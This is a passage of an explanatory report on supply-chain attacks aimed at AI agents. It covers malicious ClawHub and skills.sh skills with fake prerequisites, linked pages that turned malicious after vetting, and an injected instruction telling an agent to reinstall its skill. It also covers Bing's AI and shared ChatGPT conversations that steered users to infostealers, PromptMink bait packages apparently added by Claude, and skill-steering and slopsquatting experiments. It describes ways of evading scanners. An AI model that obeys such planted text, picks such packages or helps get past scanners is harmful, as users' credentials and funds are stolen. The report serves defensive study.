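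OpenClaw warned at the time that this was "not a silver bullet", because an instruction in plain language won't match the signature of any known virus. No antivirus program flagged one of the ClawHavoc skills, which claimed to fetch stock prices, because its package contained almost no code. It contained a request to install something and directions for getting it. VirusTotal summed this up as "The malware is the workflow." When VirusTotal submitted the Mac version of the malware itself to antivirus programs, 16 of them recognised it, but a scan limited to the skill's package would never have reached it.

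A language model that reads the instructions is meant to close this gap, and VirusTotal's model flagged the stock-price skill. But the model has to classify a request to install a program as suspicious or not, and a legitimate skill may contain almost the same request. Trend Micro reports an example that VirusTotal had labelled benign.

ClawHub's scanning still missed obvious cases in the spring. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that it had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May for users of the charting site TradingView, had the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc but delivered a different infostealer from a new server. ClawHub's audit gave one a "Pass" and had no verdict on the other. Unit 42 does not explain why. A scanner tuned to let legitimate prerequisites through might well miss fake ones, but more than 300 skills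 had used this pattern three months earlier, and Koi had published examples of it.

The publisher of another of the five skills had padded a file with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, which made it too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had described this skill publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. The server that had delivered Atomic in the first wave was also still running. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that it would also use a scanner from NVIDIA.

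Adding more scanners is of limited help. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, published by The Next Web, mentions research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills that any of them had flagged. A marketplace would block almost nothing if it waited for all seven to agree, and would probably block many harmless skills if it acted on any single alarm. The security company Trail of Bits also got test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners used by skills.sh, another large skill registry. It concluded that an attacker can keep changing a package until it passes, while a scanner checks a fixed package.

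### A page that changed after the check

An attacker may not need to change the package. In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that AIR, a young security company, had run an experiment with a skill that helped people build a web page using Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that was not part of ClawHub. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared with the collection's roughly 36,000 stars. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

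The skill told the agent to install a Stitch development kit by following the documentation at a link, and contained no installation steps itself. The link belonged to AIR and at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, all passed the skill. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

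AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents in this way, but sources differ on what that number counts. According to The Hacker News, AIR counted agents by the email addresses it received, which it could receive only if the script had run. The figure would then be the number of machines or users that ran the script. Antipov (2026), in *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»*, uses the same figure for installations of the skill, but also explains that the addresses helped to count the agents that followed the instruction. If 26,000 is the number of installations, the script probably ran on fewer machines, because some of those who installed the skill may never have used it after the page changed.

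Nobody outside AIR has confirmed either version, and the company was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. The published accounts do not report which models were involved, how many agents opened the changed page and refused, or how many users approved the script. Trend Micro's test did compare models, but it gave no numbers. AIR's method is more certain than its total, since the scanners did examine only the package. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky, because those pages can change after somebody has vetted the skill.

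From the start, the link went to a site that had Stitch in its name but did not belong to Google, even while the site was sending visitors on to Google's real documentation. An agent that checked who ran the site before installing a supposed Google product could have noticed the mismatch, whatever the page contained that day. A scanner could have made the same check.

A link in a skill can become dangerous even if the skill's author is honest. In a second project, AIR found 925 skills that depended on links whose addresses had lapsed, and it registered those addresses itself. *Partnering with Air*, by AIR's investor Sequoia, claims that this gave AIR control of roughly 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. That figure appears to be the number of agents AIR could have reached, not the number that ran anything. In September, *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting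 to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a similar finding by the company Manifold Security. The made-up web addresses that 349 skills used as examples now sent some visitors to scams.

### Criminals with the same method

By the summer, criminals were also changing linked pages. On 6 August, Zenity (2026) reported finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries. More than 30% of the dangerous ones got Claude Code and OpenClaw to download files from an attacker's server and run them. One had over 250,000 installs and had gone undetected for several months, long enough to become one of its registry's 150 most popular skills. Another contained text telling the agent to rewrite its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it.

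The largest group was on skills.sh, which the cloud company Vercel runs. Attackers copied real skills and published them under similar names. MindStudio's *AI Agent Swarm Attacks* dates the campaign from 11 July to 2 August and describes how the linked page stayed harmless for weeks, then began to serve code that searched for passwords and keys. AIR had demonstrated the same switch in June. The registry scanned its skills throughout the campaign and displayed warnings before installation.

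One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installs. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity itself stressed this was a count of downloads, not victims. The count would include people who installed a copy before the switch, never used it again and so were not robbed. It does show that the skills had become popular, so their popularity was no evidence that they were safe.

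Zenity tests a skill by running it instead of reading it. Its free service, AI Total, gives the skill to a live agent in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and files, and records which sites the agent contacts, what it installs and what it accesses. This would catch a fake prerequisite if the malware is already on the linked page, even if the skill contains only a sentence and a link. But a page that is harmless during the test could become malicious later, so somebody would have to repeat the test for as long as people use the skill. Zenity sells security for agents, but the argument for observing behaviour does not depend on its figures.

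Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users still have to delete the copies on their own machines. Deleting the skill may not be enough, because Unit 42 found that some of the fake updaters from the first ClawHub wave had also set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attacker's server after the skill was gone.

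## AI search answers and shared chats that led people to malware

The fake prerequisites on ClawHub could deceive either an agent or its user. In two other incidents, people installed the malware themselves after following what looked like help from an AI system. Both incidents began with a search and ended with an infostealer, but the AI system itself chose the malicious source in only one of them. In that incident, in February 2026, Bing's AI recommended a criminal's page. Two months earlier, criminals had used ChatGPT and Grok to produce bad advice and then used Google to put it in front of people.

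### Bing's answer for "OpenClaw Windows"

In early February, someone who wanted to run OpenClaw on Windows searched Bing for "OpenClaw Windows". Huntress, the security company that traced the infection, reports in *Malware, from the Outside!* that Bing's AI answer linked directly to a GitHub project. The project and the organisation that owned it were both called openclaw-installer, but neither was connected to OpenClaw. The user downloaded the installer and ran it.

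A criminal wrote the page, but nobody is known to have tampered with Bing. Huntress concludes that putting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it recommended. That may be right, but Huntress offers no evidence about how Bing selects its sources, and the attacker could also have done something to raise the page's position. Either way, Bing's AI recommended the page even though the real OpenClaw project was also on GitHub and had hundreds of thousands of stars, the site's equivalent of likes.

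The fake page could look genuine at a glance. Most of its visible source code came from a real project by the internet company Cloudflare, but the program offered for download had no connection to that code. The account behind the page was created in September 2025 and had no public activity until 30 January, when it began advertising another project on OpenClaw's own page. An OpenClaw member closed the second of these posts as spam. The fake page's instructions for Macs fetched a program from an unrelated organisation called "puppeteerrr". Huntress writes that an experienced person would quickly see through the page. The user in this case didn't, but they were on Windows and had no reason to read the Mac instructions, which contained the clearest warning sign.

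On Windows, the installer delivered several infostealers, including Vidar. It also delivered GhostSocks, which routes criminals' internet traffic through the victim's computer, so a login with a stolen password seems to come from the victim. Antivirus software quarantined many of the files on the machine Huntress examined. Mac users would have received Atomic, the same infostealer as in the ClawHavoc skills.

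The malicious pages were online from 2 to 10 February, and GitHub removed them within eight hours of Huntress' report. A day later, a near copy appeared under another account. Huntress describes one infection, and nobody has published how many people saw Bing's answer or followed the link. Malwarebytes' *Beware of fake OpenClaw installers, even if Bing points you to GitHub* (2026) advised anyone who had recently downloaded an installer after such a search to assume their computer was compromised. Neither company's account includes a response from Microsoft, which owns Bing and GitHub, so it is unclear whether Microsoft changed how Bing's AI chooses recommendations.

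### Conversations that attackers had prepared

On 5 December 2025, Huntress investigated an Atomic infection on a Mac and found no phishing email or fake installer. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces the infection to a Google search for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two links near the top of the results led to conversations about clearing disk space, one with ChatGPT and one with xAI's chatbot Grok. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, copied a command from it and ran it.

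Both chatbots let users publish conversations on each chatbot's own site. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* explains that the attackers steered a conversation to a malicious "fix", published it, and raised the link's ranking in Google's results. Visitors were therefore reading an attacker's old exchange with a chatbot, which had not searched for a source or answered a question for them.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT and Grok missed the danger or repeated text that the attacker dictated. The command was encoded so that a reader couldn't see what it fetched, and Huntress does not publish the prompts. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* says that Huntress tested both chatbots and that both reproduced the attack. Huntress' own report says only that its researchers repeated the Google searches with different wording, got similar results,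 and found matching instructions in conversations on both sites.

The accounts also differ on how the links reached the top of the page. Huntress calls them highly ranked results and blames manipulation of the search engine, while Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) describes them as ads. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* reports that repeating the search brought up the ChatGPT link at the top of the sponsored results, so at least that link was probably an ad. If so, somebody paid for its position, which is no evidence that Google ranked the advice as useful.

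The page was a real ChatGPT page, with numbered steps and a promise that the command "does not touch your personal data". macOS's security check on downloaded programs doesn't inspect commands that a user pastes into the command window. The only obstacle was a request for the Mac's password. The Eclectic Light Company noticed that the request asked for a "System Password", where macOS would ask only for a "Password", and that it displayed the characters as the user typed them. People who often use the command window might notice these flaws, but they are less likely to need a guide to freeing disk space.

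The malware used the password to take full control of the Mac, and it restarted itself within a second if stopped. It stole passwords and files, and it replaced two cryptocurrency wallet programs with copies that asked for the owner's recovery phrase, which is all a thief needs to empty the wallet.

IT Brew (2025) dates Huntress's report to 9 December, and Engadget found that the ChatGPT link stayed on Google for at least half a day after publication. People could therefore come across the conversations for at least four days. The sponsored links disappeared while The Eclectic Light Company was preparing its article. Huntress reports no response from Google, OpenAI or xAI. After a similar malicious ad for Claude plugins, Google told 404 Media that it had removed the ad and suspended the account. It also said it catches the vast majority of such ads before they run.

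### Why a known site and a top position are weak evidence

Anyone can publish on GitHub, and any user can publish a ChatGPT conversation, so a page's address shows who runs the site but not who wrote the page. A name such as openclaw-installer doesn't identify the author either, because GitHub lets people register names that include someone else's product. IT Brew (2026) reports that people trying to catch up with new software may turn to unproven installers that look legitimate.

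A high position in search results can be weak evidence that a page is genuine when a product is new and few genuine pages compete for the same words. Microsoft (2026) describes an example from 24 April 2026. Within hours of the Chinese company DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, somebody spent about 45 minutes setting up a fake GitHub project for it. The page had DeepSeek's logo, real benchmark results and a file written to help AI search tools find it. The first known victim downloaded the malware about four hours later.

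DeepSeek had not published V4 on GitHub, so there was no official version there for the fake to compete with. Four days after the fake appeared, Microsoft found it ranked first on Bing for one query, above DeepSeek's official page on another site. On Google, the fake and two copies of it took three of the top four places. It was the only result on GitHub for two searches about installing V4. Microsoft says that people also reached it through AI-assisted search, but the searches it documents are ordinary ones, so the case is weaker evidence about AI answers than the OpenClaw incident. The two cases may be related, because Microsoft connects the DeepSeek malware to a larger operation whose files include an OpenClaw archive and a program with the same original name as the one Huntress found.

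The fake also collected 91 stars in four days, and Microsoft could not confirm how many came from real people. One person can set up the site, name, logo and perhaps the stars in an afternoon, so finding all of them together is little more evidence that a project is genuine than finding one. An AI recommendation based on the same page adds no independent evidence, although it may look like a second opinion.

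The DeepSeek page had other suspicious details. It contained no model code, one author had made every change in a single burst, and it named two different licences. An AI search tool could check these details faster than a person. It could also check whether the developer's own site links to the download, which is better evidence because the attacker doesn't control that site.

### Similar cases later in 2026

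Most of the later cases resemble the December conversations more than the Bing answer. In July, people who searched Bing for the Claude desktop app reached a fake download page on Anthropic's site. An attacker had made the page with Artifacts, which lets users publish small web pages created with Claude. The page led to a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer, and Huntress says the campaign hit more than 29 organisations. The page carried Anthropic's standard notice that the content was "user-generated and unverified", but this evidently didn't stop everyone. Anthropic had removed the page by 22 July, yet infections continued through August because the malware came from a different site that was still sending people to it.

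In another case, a sponsored Google result led a Mac user to a shared Claude conversation disguised as an installation guide from Apple Support. A command in the conversation installed an infostealer. According to Huntress, the security company Cato Networks reported a variant in August that offered a fake download of OpenAI's Codex.

Attackers also built a bot called "Plus 5.6" with OpenAI's Custom GPT feature, which lets users make their own versions of ChatGPT. The name made it sound like an official model. Palmer (2026), in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*, reports that the campaign targeted people searching Google for ChatGPT. The bot was on the real ChatGPT site, but it sent visitors to a ClickFix page elsewhere. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, writes that the malware could access the victim's files, screen,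 webcam and microphone. The attackers again chose where to send people, so the case doesn't show ChatGPT choosing a bad source.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots still make that mistake. According to ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (September 2026), ChatGPT's search answers "routinely" linked to sites already classified as unsafe, and some answers from the previous 30 days linked to malicious code. However, "routinely" is not a rate, and ESET sells protection against such sites.

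The company Podqi measured how often chatbots' answers include risky shopping sites. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper against it. The rates may be quite different for software, but the task is similar because the chatbot must still determine whether a site belongs to the brand it names. Smaller brands fared worst, perhaps because they have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes, which may also explain why the fake DeepSeek page did so well.

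### Whether people question an assistant's advice

No published experiment seems to have measured how often people install malware because an assistant recommends it. The closest is one of nine tasks in *Are You Sure?*, a study of 303 people. Participants asked a coding assistant to suggest a package, and the assistant recommended a malicious lookalike because the researchers had planted a false guide among its documents. Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, none of the IT professionals said afterwards that they had noticed anything unusual, compared with 8.1% of the others.

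The study presents this as a sign that expertise can make people more vulnerable. But 8.1% probably means three people out of 37, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The question also measured whether people noticed the problem, not whether they would have installed the package. Even a careful participant had little to notice apart from the package's name.

Across all nine tasks, 8.6% of people with the general warning noticed something wrong, compared with 20% of those with a constant reminder and 25% of those with an alert that interrupted the task. These figures need some caution because *Are You Sure?* describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. Still, most people in every group noticed nothing. Those who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often ended up trusting the assistant more, apparently because they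 took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* recorded how fifteen people, none of them security professionals, set up a Windows computer with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave good advice for three tasks, then deliberately bad advice for two. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. One task involved installing software, but the programs were genuine antivirus products, and the bad advice was to run several at once. Participants had no internet access, so they couldn't check the chatbot's advice.

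One participant had little confidence in the chatbot's firewall instructions but followed them anyway because they had no experience of their own to rely on. A person searching for help with an unfamiliar computer problem may be in a similar position. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) also found that people were significantly susceptible to covertly manipulative assistants. The trial split 233 participants between two such assistants and a neutral one, but the decisions were hypothetical and concerned money and personal conflicts.

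In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which assistants to believe. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, and they resisted it no better than they resisted the always-right one.

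An infostealer is designed to work unnoticed, so its victim may not find out until money or an account disappears, and may never connect the loss to a command they ran weeks earlier. However, Jones and colleagues also found that live conversations were much more persuasive than simply stating the answer. The shared ChatGPT page was something between the two, since it explained every step but couldn't respond to a reader's doubts.

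## PromptMink: malicious packages written to appeal to coding agents

Developers often let coding agents choose which packages to use. In April 2026 ReversingLabs, which sells tools for checking software, reported that North Korean hackers had been publishing malicious packages designed to get agents to choose them, in a campaign it named PromptMink. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) counts more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, almost all of them on npm, and describes two cases in which agents seem to have used one of the packages.

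Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group that The Hacker News' *New Wave of DPRK Attacks Uses AI* (2026) also connects with North Korea's fraudulent IT workers. Some of his evidence is weak, since many criminals target cryptocurrency or use the same popular web host. The packages' overlap with those from the group's earlier campaigns is stronger evidence. The security company Panther reached the same conclusion in May "with high confidence", although it drew partly on ReversingLabs' findings.

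### The bait and the dependency beneath it

The attackers built their packages in two layers, the upper of which is bait. One bait package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, offers functions for creating and trading tokens on Solana, a cryptocurrency network, and its own code contains no malware. Like most packages, it has many dependencies. Most of these are popular packages, but a few belong to the attackers.

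Only a few of the packages steal data. The main one, @validate-sdk/v2, poses as a tool for checking data, but its code searches the project for files where developers commonly keep passwords and wallet keys, and sends those files to the attackers. Anyone who installs the bait automatically gets this package too. Because the theft happens when a program uses the package, npm's later restriction on install scripts would probably not have prevented it.

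The attackers first benefited from this arrangement on 7 October 2025, when npm removed the original malicious dependency, @hash-validator/v2, which ReversingLabs had been detecting since 25 September. Within hours, the attackers republished the same code as @validate-sdk/v2, keeping the version number, and then updated the bait to depend on it. They used the tactic again on 20 November, updating another bait package to depend on @validate-sdk/v2 as the security company JFrog published a report on part of the campaign.

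npm had removed the package that contained the malware, so the bait kept its name, its history and any links to it. If npm had also removed the bait, the attackers would have had to build up a new one from nothing. There is a reason for a registry to hesitate, though. A bait package and a victim's package can look alike from the outside, because both consist of clean code that depends on malware.

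The bait package, *@solana-launchpad/sdk*, had a modest reputation. In April 2026, about seven months after it first appeared, Socket's page for it showed only 59 downloads a week, some of which may have come from security scanners. But it had 14 published versions by then, which might reassure someone checking only that the package was not brand new.

Meanwhile, the attackers kept changing the malware to avoid detection. In February 2026, @validate-sdk/v2 grew from about 5 kilobytes to 85 megabytes, a very odd size for a tool that checks data, because they had packed the code into an executable that is harder for scanners and language models to read. In March they switched to another compiled form. Later versions also copied whole projects and gave the attackers a way to log in to the victim's machine. The attackers seem to have used a language model to write much of this. One README still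 contained a question from the model's output about whether it should "also obfuscate the README a bit".

### Two traces of agents using the bait

The earlier trace comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. In January 2026 a bot called Zora posted that it had created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or a trend. In a later comment about the hardest part of creating it, the bot mentioned that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed.

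A Moltbook post is poor evidence of what an agent did by itself. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the forum had no way to distinguish an agent from a person posting as one, and that outsiders could edit existing posts until 1 February. Zora's owner also commented on the package on X, so an outsider probably didn't invent the story. But the owner may have suggested the package, and Pezo's account doesn't explain how Zora came across it.

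The later trace is openpaw-graveyard, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. Its publisher, Purple Squirrel Media, appears to have built it for Solana Foundation's *Graveyard Hackathon* (2026), a programming competition that began on 12 February and asked for a working demo or prototype. On 28 February, a commit (a saved set of changes to a project) added @solana-launchpad/sdk as a dependency and listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author.

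The bait package brought in @validate-sdk/v2, which ReversingLabs had been detecting as malicious for almost five months. This made the malware part of openpaw-graveyard, a trading agent that handles people's wallets. Because openpaw-graveyard is an npm package, anyone who installed it could also receive the malware. Pezo writes that this gave the attackers access to users' wallets and funds, but he doesn't report any stolen money or say how many people ran the agent.

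### What a co-author line can prove

The co-author line most likely appears because someone was working with Claude Code and it made the commit. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code adds such a line to commits by default, with the name of the model in use. The line is therefore weak support for ReversingLabs' claim, in its headline, that Claude added the malware.

The line doesn't record what the person had asked for. They may have described the trading agent and left Claude to find a suitable package, in which case Claude chose badly. They may equally have found @solana-launchpad/sdk themselves and told Claude to use it, in which case Claude missed a chance to warn them but didn't choose the package. They may even have edited the list of dependencies by hand and only had Claude save the changes. A transcript of the session could show which of these happened, but Pezo does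 not cite one.

Co-author lines can also be wrong. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* describes a March 2026 change that made Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, credit the company's Copilot assistant on commits by people who had not used it. Users can edit or remove the line Claude Code adds, and anyone can type one by hand.

Authorship in this campaign needs careful checking because the operators have faked it. In May 2026 Panther's Alessandra Rizzo, in *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network*, described malicious commits that carried the names of real open-source developers. One supposedly came from a well-known Swedish contributor but had a Korean time zone in its time stamp. Another was a failed forgery, with a piece of code where the author's name should have been. Still, Pezo treats openpaw-graveyard as a victim, and there is no sign that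 anyone forged its Claude line. Claude was probably involved, and it is a reasonable guess that it picked the package.

### Whom the documentation was written for

Pezo infers that the attackers' real targets "might have been" coding agents looking for a package to fit their task. He bases this on how many packages the attackers published and on READMEs that advertise how well each one does its job, and he takes the two traces as support. Elsewhere he writes without hedging that the packages have fooled agents more successfully than people.

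He gives no figures for people, so that comparison is unsupported. The public traces would also be skewed toward agents even if most users of the bait were human, because Claude Code labels its commits and Zora posted about its work, whereas a developer who installs a package by hand usually leaves no public sign of how they chose it.

The bait's README is ordinary documentation for programmers, with sample code and lists of functions and requirements. Nothing in it is addressed to an AI. Detailed documentation probably does make agents more likely to choose a package, because they often have to match a package to a task from text alone. Human developers like it for the same reason. A language model can also write pages of it easily, so attackers who were already using one for their malware would have had polished READMEs whether they hoped to deceive agents or people.

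Rizzo's findings show that the same malware was also aimed at people. She found more than 100 GitHub projects, mostly trading bots, that included malicious packages from three related families, and PromptMink was in over 45 of them. Verified accounts on X promoted some of the projects, a Reddit user linked to one under a post about earning $100,000 a month, and automated accounts had inflated their star counts. Such promotion is unlikely to lead a coding agent to start a trading bot. However, she dates this network from February 2026, five months after the first package that ReversingLabs found, so it doesn't show whether the early packages were aimed at people or agents.

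Pezo's best argument is that attackers can rehearse on a model in private, a point Guardio had already made about scams. In this case, they would rewrite a README until the model picked their package. ReversingLabs calls this abuse of "LLM Optimization", after the practice of writing web pages so that chatbots recommend them. The company has no evidence that Famous Chollima did this. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published in July 2026, mentions that attackers "are beginning to probe AI-based code systems". This makes rehearsal more plausible but doesn't link it to PromptMink.

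ReversingLabs also has a commercial reason to emphasise agents, since it offers a service that supplies them with its warnings about packages. The public evidence suggests that the bait was meant for anyone who builds cryptocurrency software, with or without an agent, and the campaign might have looked much the same if the attackers had never thought about agents.

### Choosing a package and obeying an instruction

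Whatever the attackers intended, PromptMink differs from the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, which contained an order for the agent to install a package. An agent could have resisted that order by asking whether the file had any authority, and much of the work on prompt injection aims to make models do this.

The same defence does nothing against a bait package. Suppose a developer asks for a program that creates Solana tokens. The agent has to use a package or write a lot of difficult code itself, and it would normally choose a package by reading documentation. If it treats the README only as information and ignores any orders in it, it may still pick @solana-launchpad/sdk, because the README contains no orders and most of the information is probably true. The package appears to work as described, and the agent mistakenly treats a good description as evidence of safety.

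To avoid that mistake, the agent needs facts that the README's author doesn't control. It could check who publishes the dependencies, or whether the Solana service's own site links to the package. A person reviewing the agent's work would also find the package hard to spot, because a Solana package in a Solana program looks like any other dependency. An order to install something unrelated to the task may stand out more in a transcript.

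Skills blur the distinction, because a skill for programmers can properly tell the agent which packages to prefer, and the user has agreed to that by loading the skill. If the preferred package is malicious, the agent makes a bad choice by following a legitimate kind of instruction.

### An experiment on steering the choice

In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a skill can push a model towards a package. They altered a harmless skill so that it favoured a package they chose, usually one called awesome_request. They then gave the models routine Python tasks that would normally call for requests, a popular package for communicating with websites. A language model had written some tasks, and others came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers post questions. An attempt counted as a success if the researchers' package appeared among the imports, install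 commands or listed dependencies in the model's answer. The packages in the experiment were harmless.

The researchers compared a skill that simply recommended the package with one whose wording an automated process had refined. They tested both on five open models with four sets of tasks. The table gives each model's lowest and highest success rates across the four sets.

| Model | Plain recommendation | Refined skill |
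|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2–13% | 39–79% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5–19% | 21–36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15–67% | 32–90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 10–63% | 52–94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 17–88% | 62–100% |

The largest model was the easiest to steer, perhaps because it follows instructions most reliably. It had rarely invented packages when given an unaltered skill, but that accuracy didn't protect it against a recommendation for a bad package. For the larger models, the attack succeeded much less often on Stack Overflow questions than on tasks written by a language model. On the largest model, the refined skill worked a little over 60% of the time on the Stack Overflow sets and at least 97% of the time on the other sets. The lower figure is the better guide because the Stack Overflow tasks are more realistic.

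Even that figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Liu and colleagues set the automated process to maximise success and did not require the wording to be inconspicuous. The percentages also suggest that each Qwen model faced only about 30 test tasks per set. All five models are small by current standards, and none is among the commercial models that most coding agents use. The models also only wrote answers, whereas an agent that went on to install the package would have had another chance to notice something wrong.

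When the skill plainly recommended "requets", a misspelling of requests, the 14B model never used it. Liu and colleagues think the models silently corrected the spelling. The refined skill got the misspelt package into 74% of the model's answers, so agents cannot rely on spelling correction instead of checking where a package comes from.

Most of the defences missed the altered skills. Liu and colleagues tried three scanners that look for known warning signs in a skill's files. Two did not flag the skills, and the third rated them low risk. The researchers also tried four more elaborate tools, most of which use language models to judge a skill. Only the one from the security company Snyk flagged the altered skills. SandyClaw, a commercial product that runs a skill in an isolated environment and monitors its behaviour, classified all of them as malicious. The researchers then reworked one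 skill to evade Snyk's tool and SandyClaw. Snyk's tool did not flag the new version, and SandyClaw downgraded it to "suspicious". The reworked skill still succeeded in 66% of answers, down from 90%.

As with the fake prerequisites on ClawHub, the altered text was hard for the scanners to detect because it resembled that of a legitimate skill. The test may also have been unusually hard for SandyClaw, since the recommended package was harmless and there was no theft to observe.

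The attack depends on the agent getting the package's name from the skill. When Liu and colleagues left the name out or disguised it heavily, the attack never succeeded. Light disguises can still work, so searching skills for suspicious names will miss some attacks. But however the skill is worded, the agent has to write the name in plain text in its code or command to get the package from the registry. A harness can look up the package at that point, along with everything it depends on.

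ReversingLabs' service for agents does this kind of lookup. In the company's demonstration, Google's Gemini used it to advise a user against @solana-launchpad/sdk. The demonstration proves little about Gemini's own judgement, because the answer was already in the database. A lookup also can't help with a malicious package that nobody has examined yet. But ReversingLabs already had a manual verdict on @validate-sdk/v2 when the commit added it to openpaw-graveyard.

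## Package names that agents used and nobody had registered

The criminals behind PromptMink had to build a package that looked worth choosing. An attacker can skip most of that work if agents already try to install a package that doesn't exist. npm and PyPI give an unregistered name to the first person who claims it. Until someone does, an agent that tries to install the package gets an error. After that, the same command installs whatever the new owner has uploaded.

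Language models invent some of these names. Others appear in documentation, for example because a company renamed a package and forgot to update its instructions. The attacker doesn't have to alter the documentation or send the agent anything. Whoever first wrote the name usually wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Misspelt names and invented names

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name one or two characters different from a popular package's name and waits for someone to mistype it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes slopsquatting as the version of this attack that language models made possible. The attacker registers a name that models tend to invent, known as a hallucinated package name, and waits for a model to suggest it. Anyone with an email address can do this, because neither npm nor PyPI reviews a first upload.

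According to USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, the attacker publishes the package, and another user then asks a model a question like the one that produced the name. If the model repeats the name, the user may install the malware.

A model can give the same wrong name to many people who ask similar questions, whereas typosquatting relies on typing errors, which the same person may not repeat. Spelling correction also helps less against invented names, since they may not be close to any real one. The two attacks do overlap, because of the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, 54 were one character away from a registered package.

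### How often models invent a name

The usual baseline is a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. In total, the models generated 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

In April 2026 Churilov asked five newer models the same programming questions, and in November he checked the package names against the live registries. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented.

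| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed among leading models. But the best of the five did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier. The best current models may do better, because stronger ones have come out since April and Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting and the two Claude models without extended thinking.

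The rates also depend on what counts as an invented name. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported figures about a quarter higher, largely because many Python packages have one name for installing and another for use in code. The package scikit-learn, for instance, is called sklearn in code. A model is right to use the second name there, but an agent that puts it in an install command gets whatever somebody has registered under that name.

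The models answered from memory, without tools. An agent can search for a package before installing it, and an error message may prompt it to look again, so the table is a better guide to a model's first guess than to what an agent finally installs. In the control run of an experiment described in a later section, seven models correctly inferred the name of a real package with little help.

### How many invented names attackers have claimed

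An attacker would prefer names that several models invent, since one registration could then reach users of all of them. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. Churilov's 104 shared names are exceptions, but outsiders could not register some of them, because npm reserves some names for the organisation that owns a prefix and PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. When Churilov sent an earlier list to PyPI's security team, they told him that 41 of the Python names were still available.

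Churilov published the shared names by mistake, and they stayed online from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which let him test whether publication attracts attackers. Publication had no visible effect, although with so few names he could have detected only a large effect. Of all 2,282 names the models had invented, 25 (roughly 1%) were registered within about six months.

Only one of those 25 is known to have carried malware. Another was empty, a third was a placeholder whose publisher said it was there to reserve the name, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, but the attackers may not have chosen those names because of AI, since many could have been ordinary typosquats. Models still invent names often enough to give attackers plenty of choice, but there is little evidence so far that attackers are registering many of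 them.

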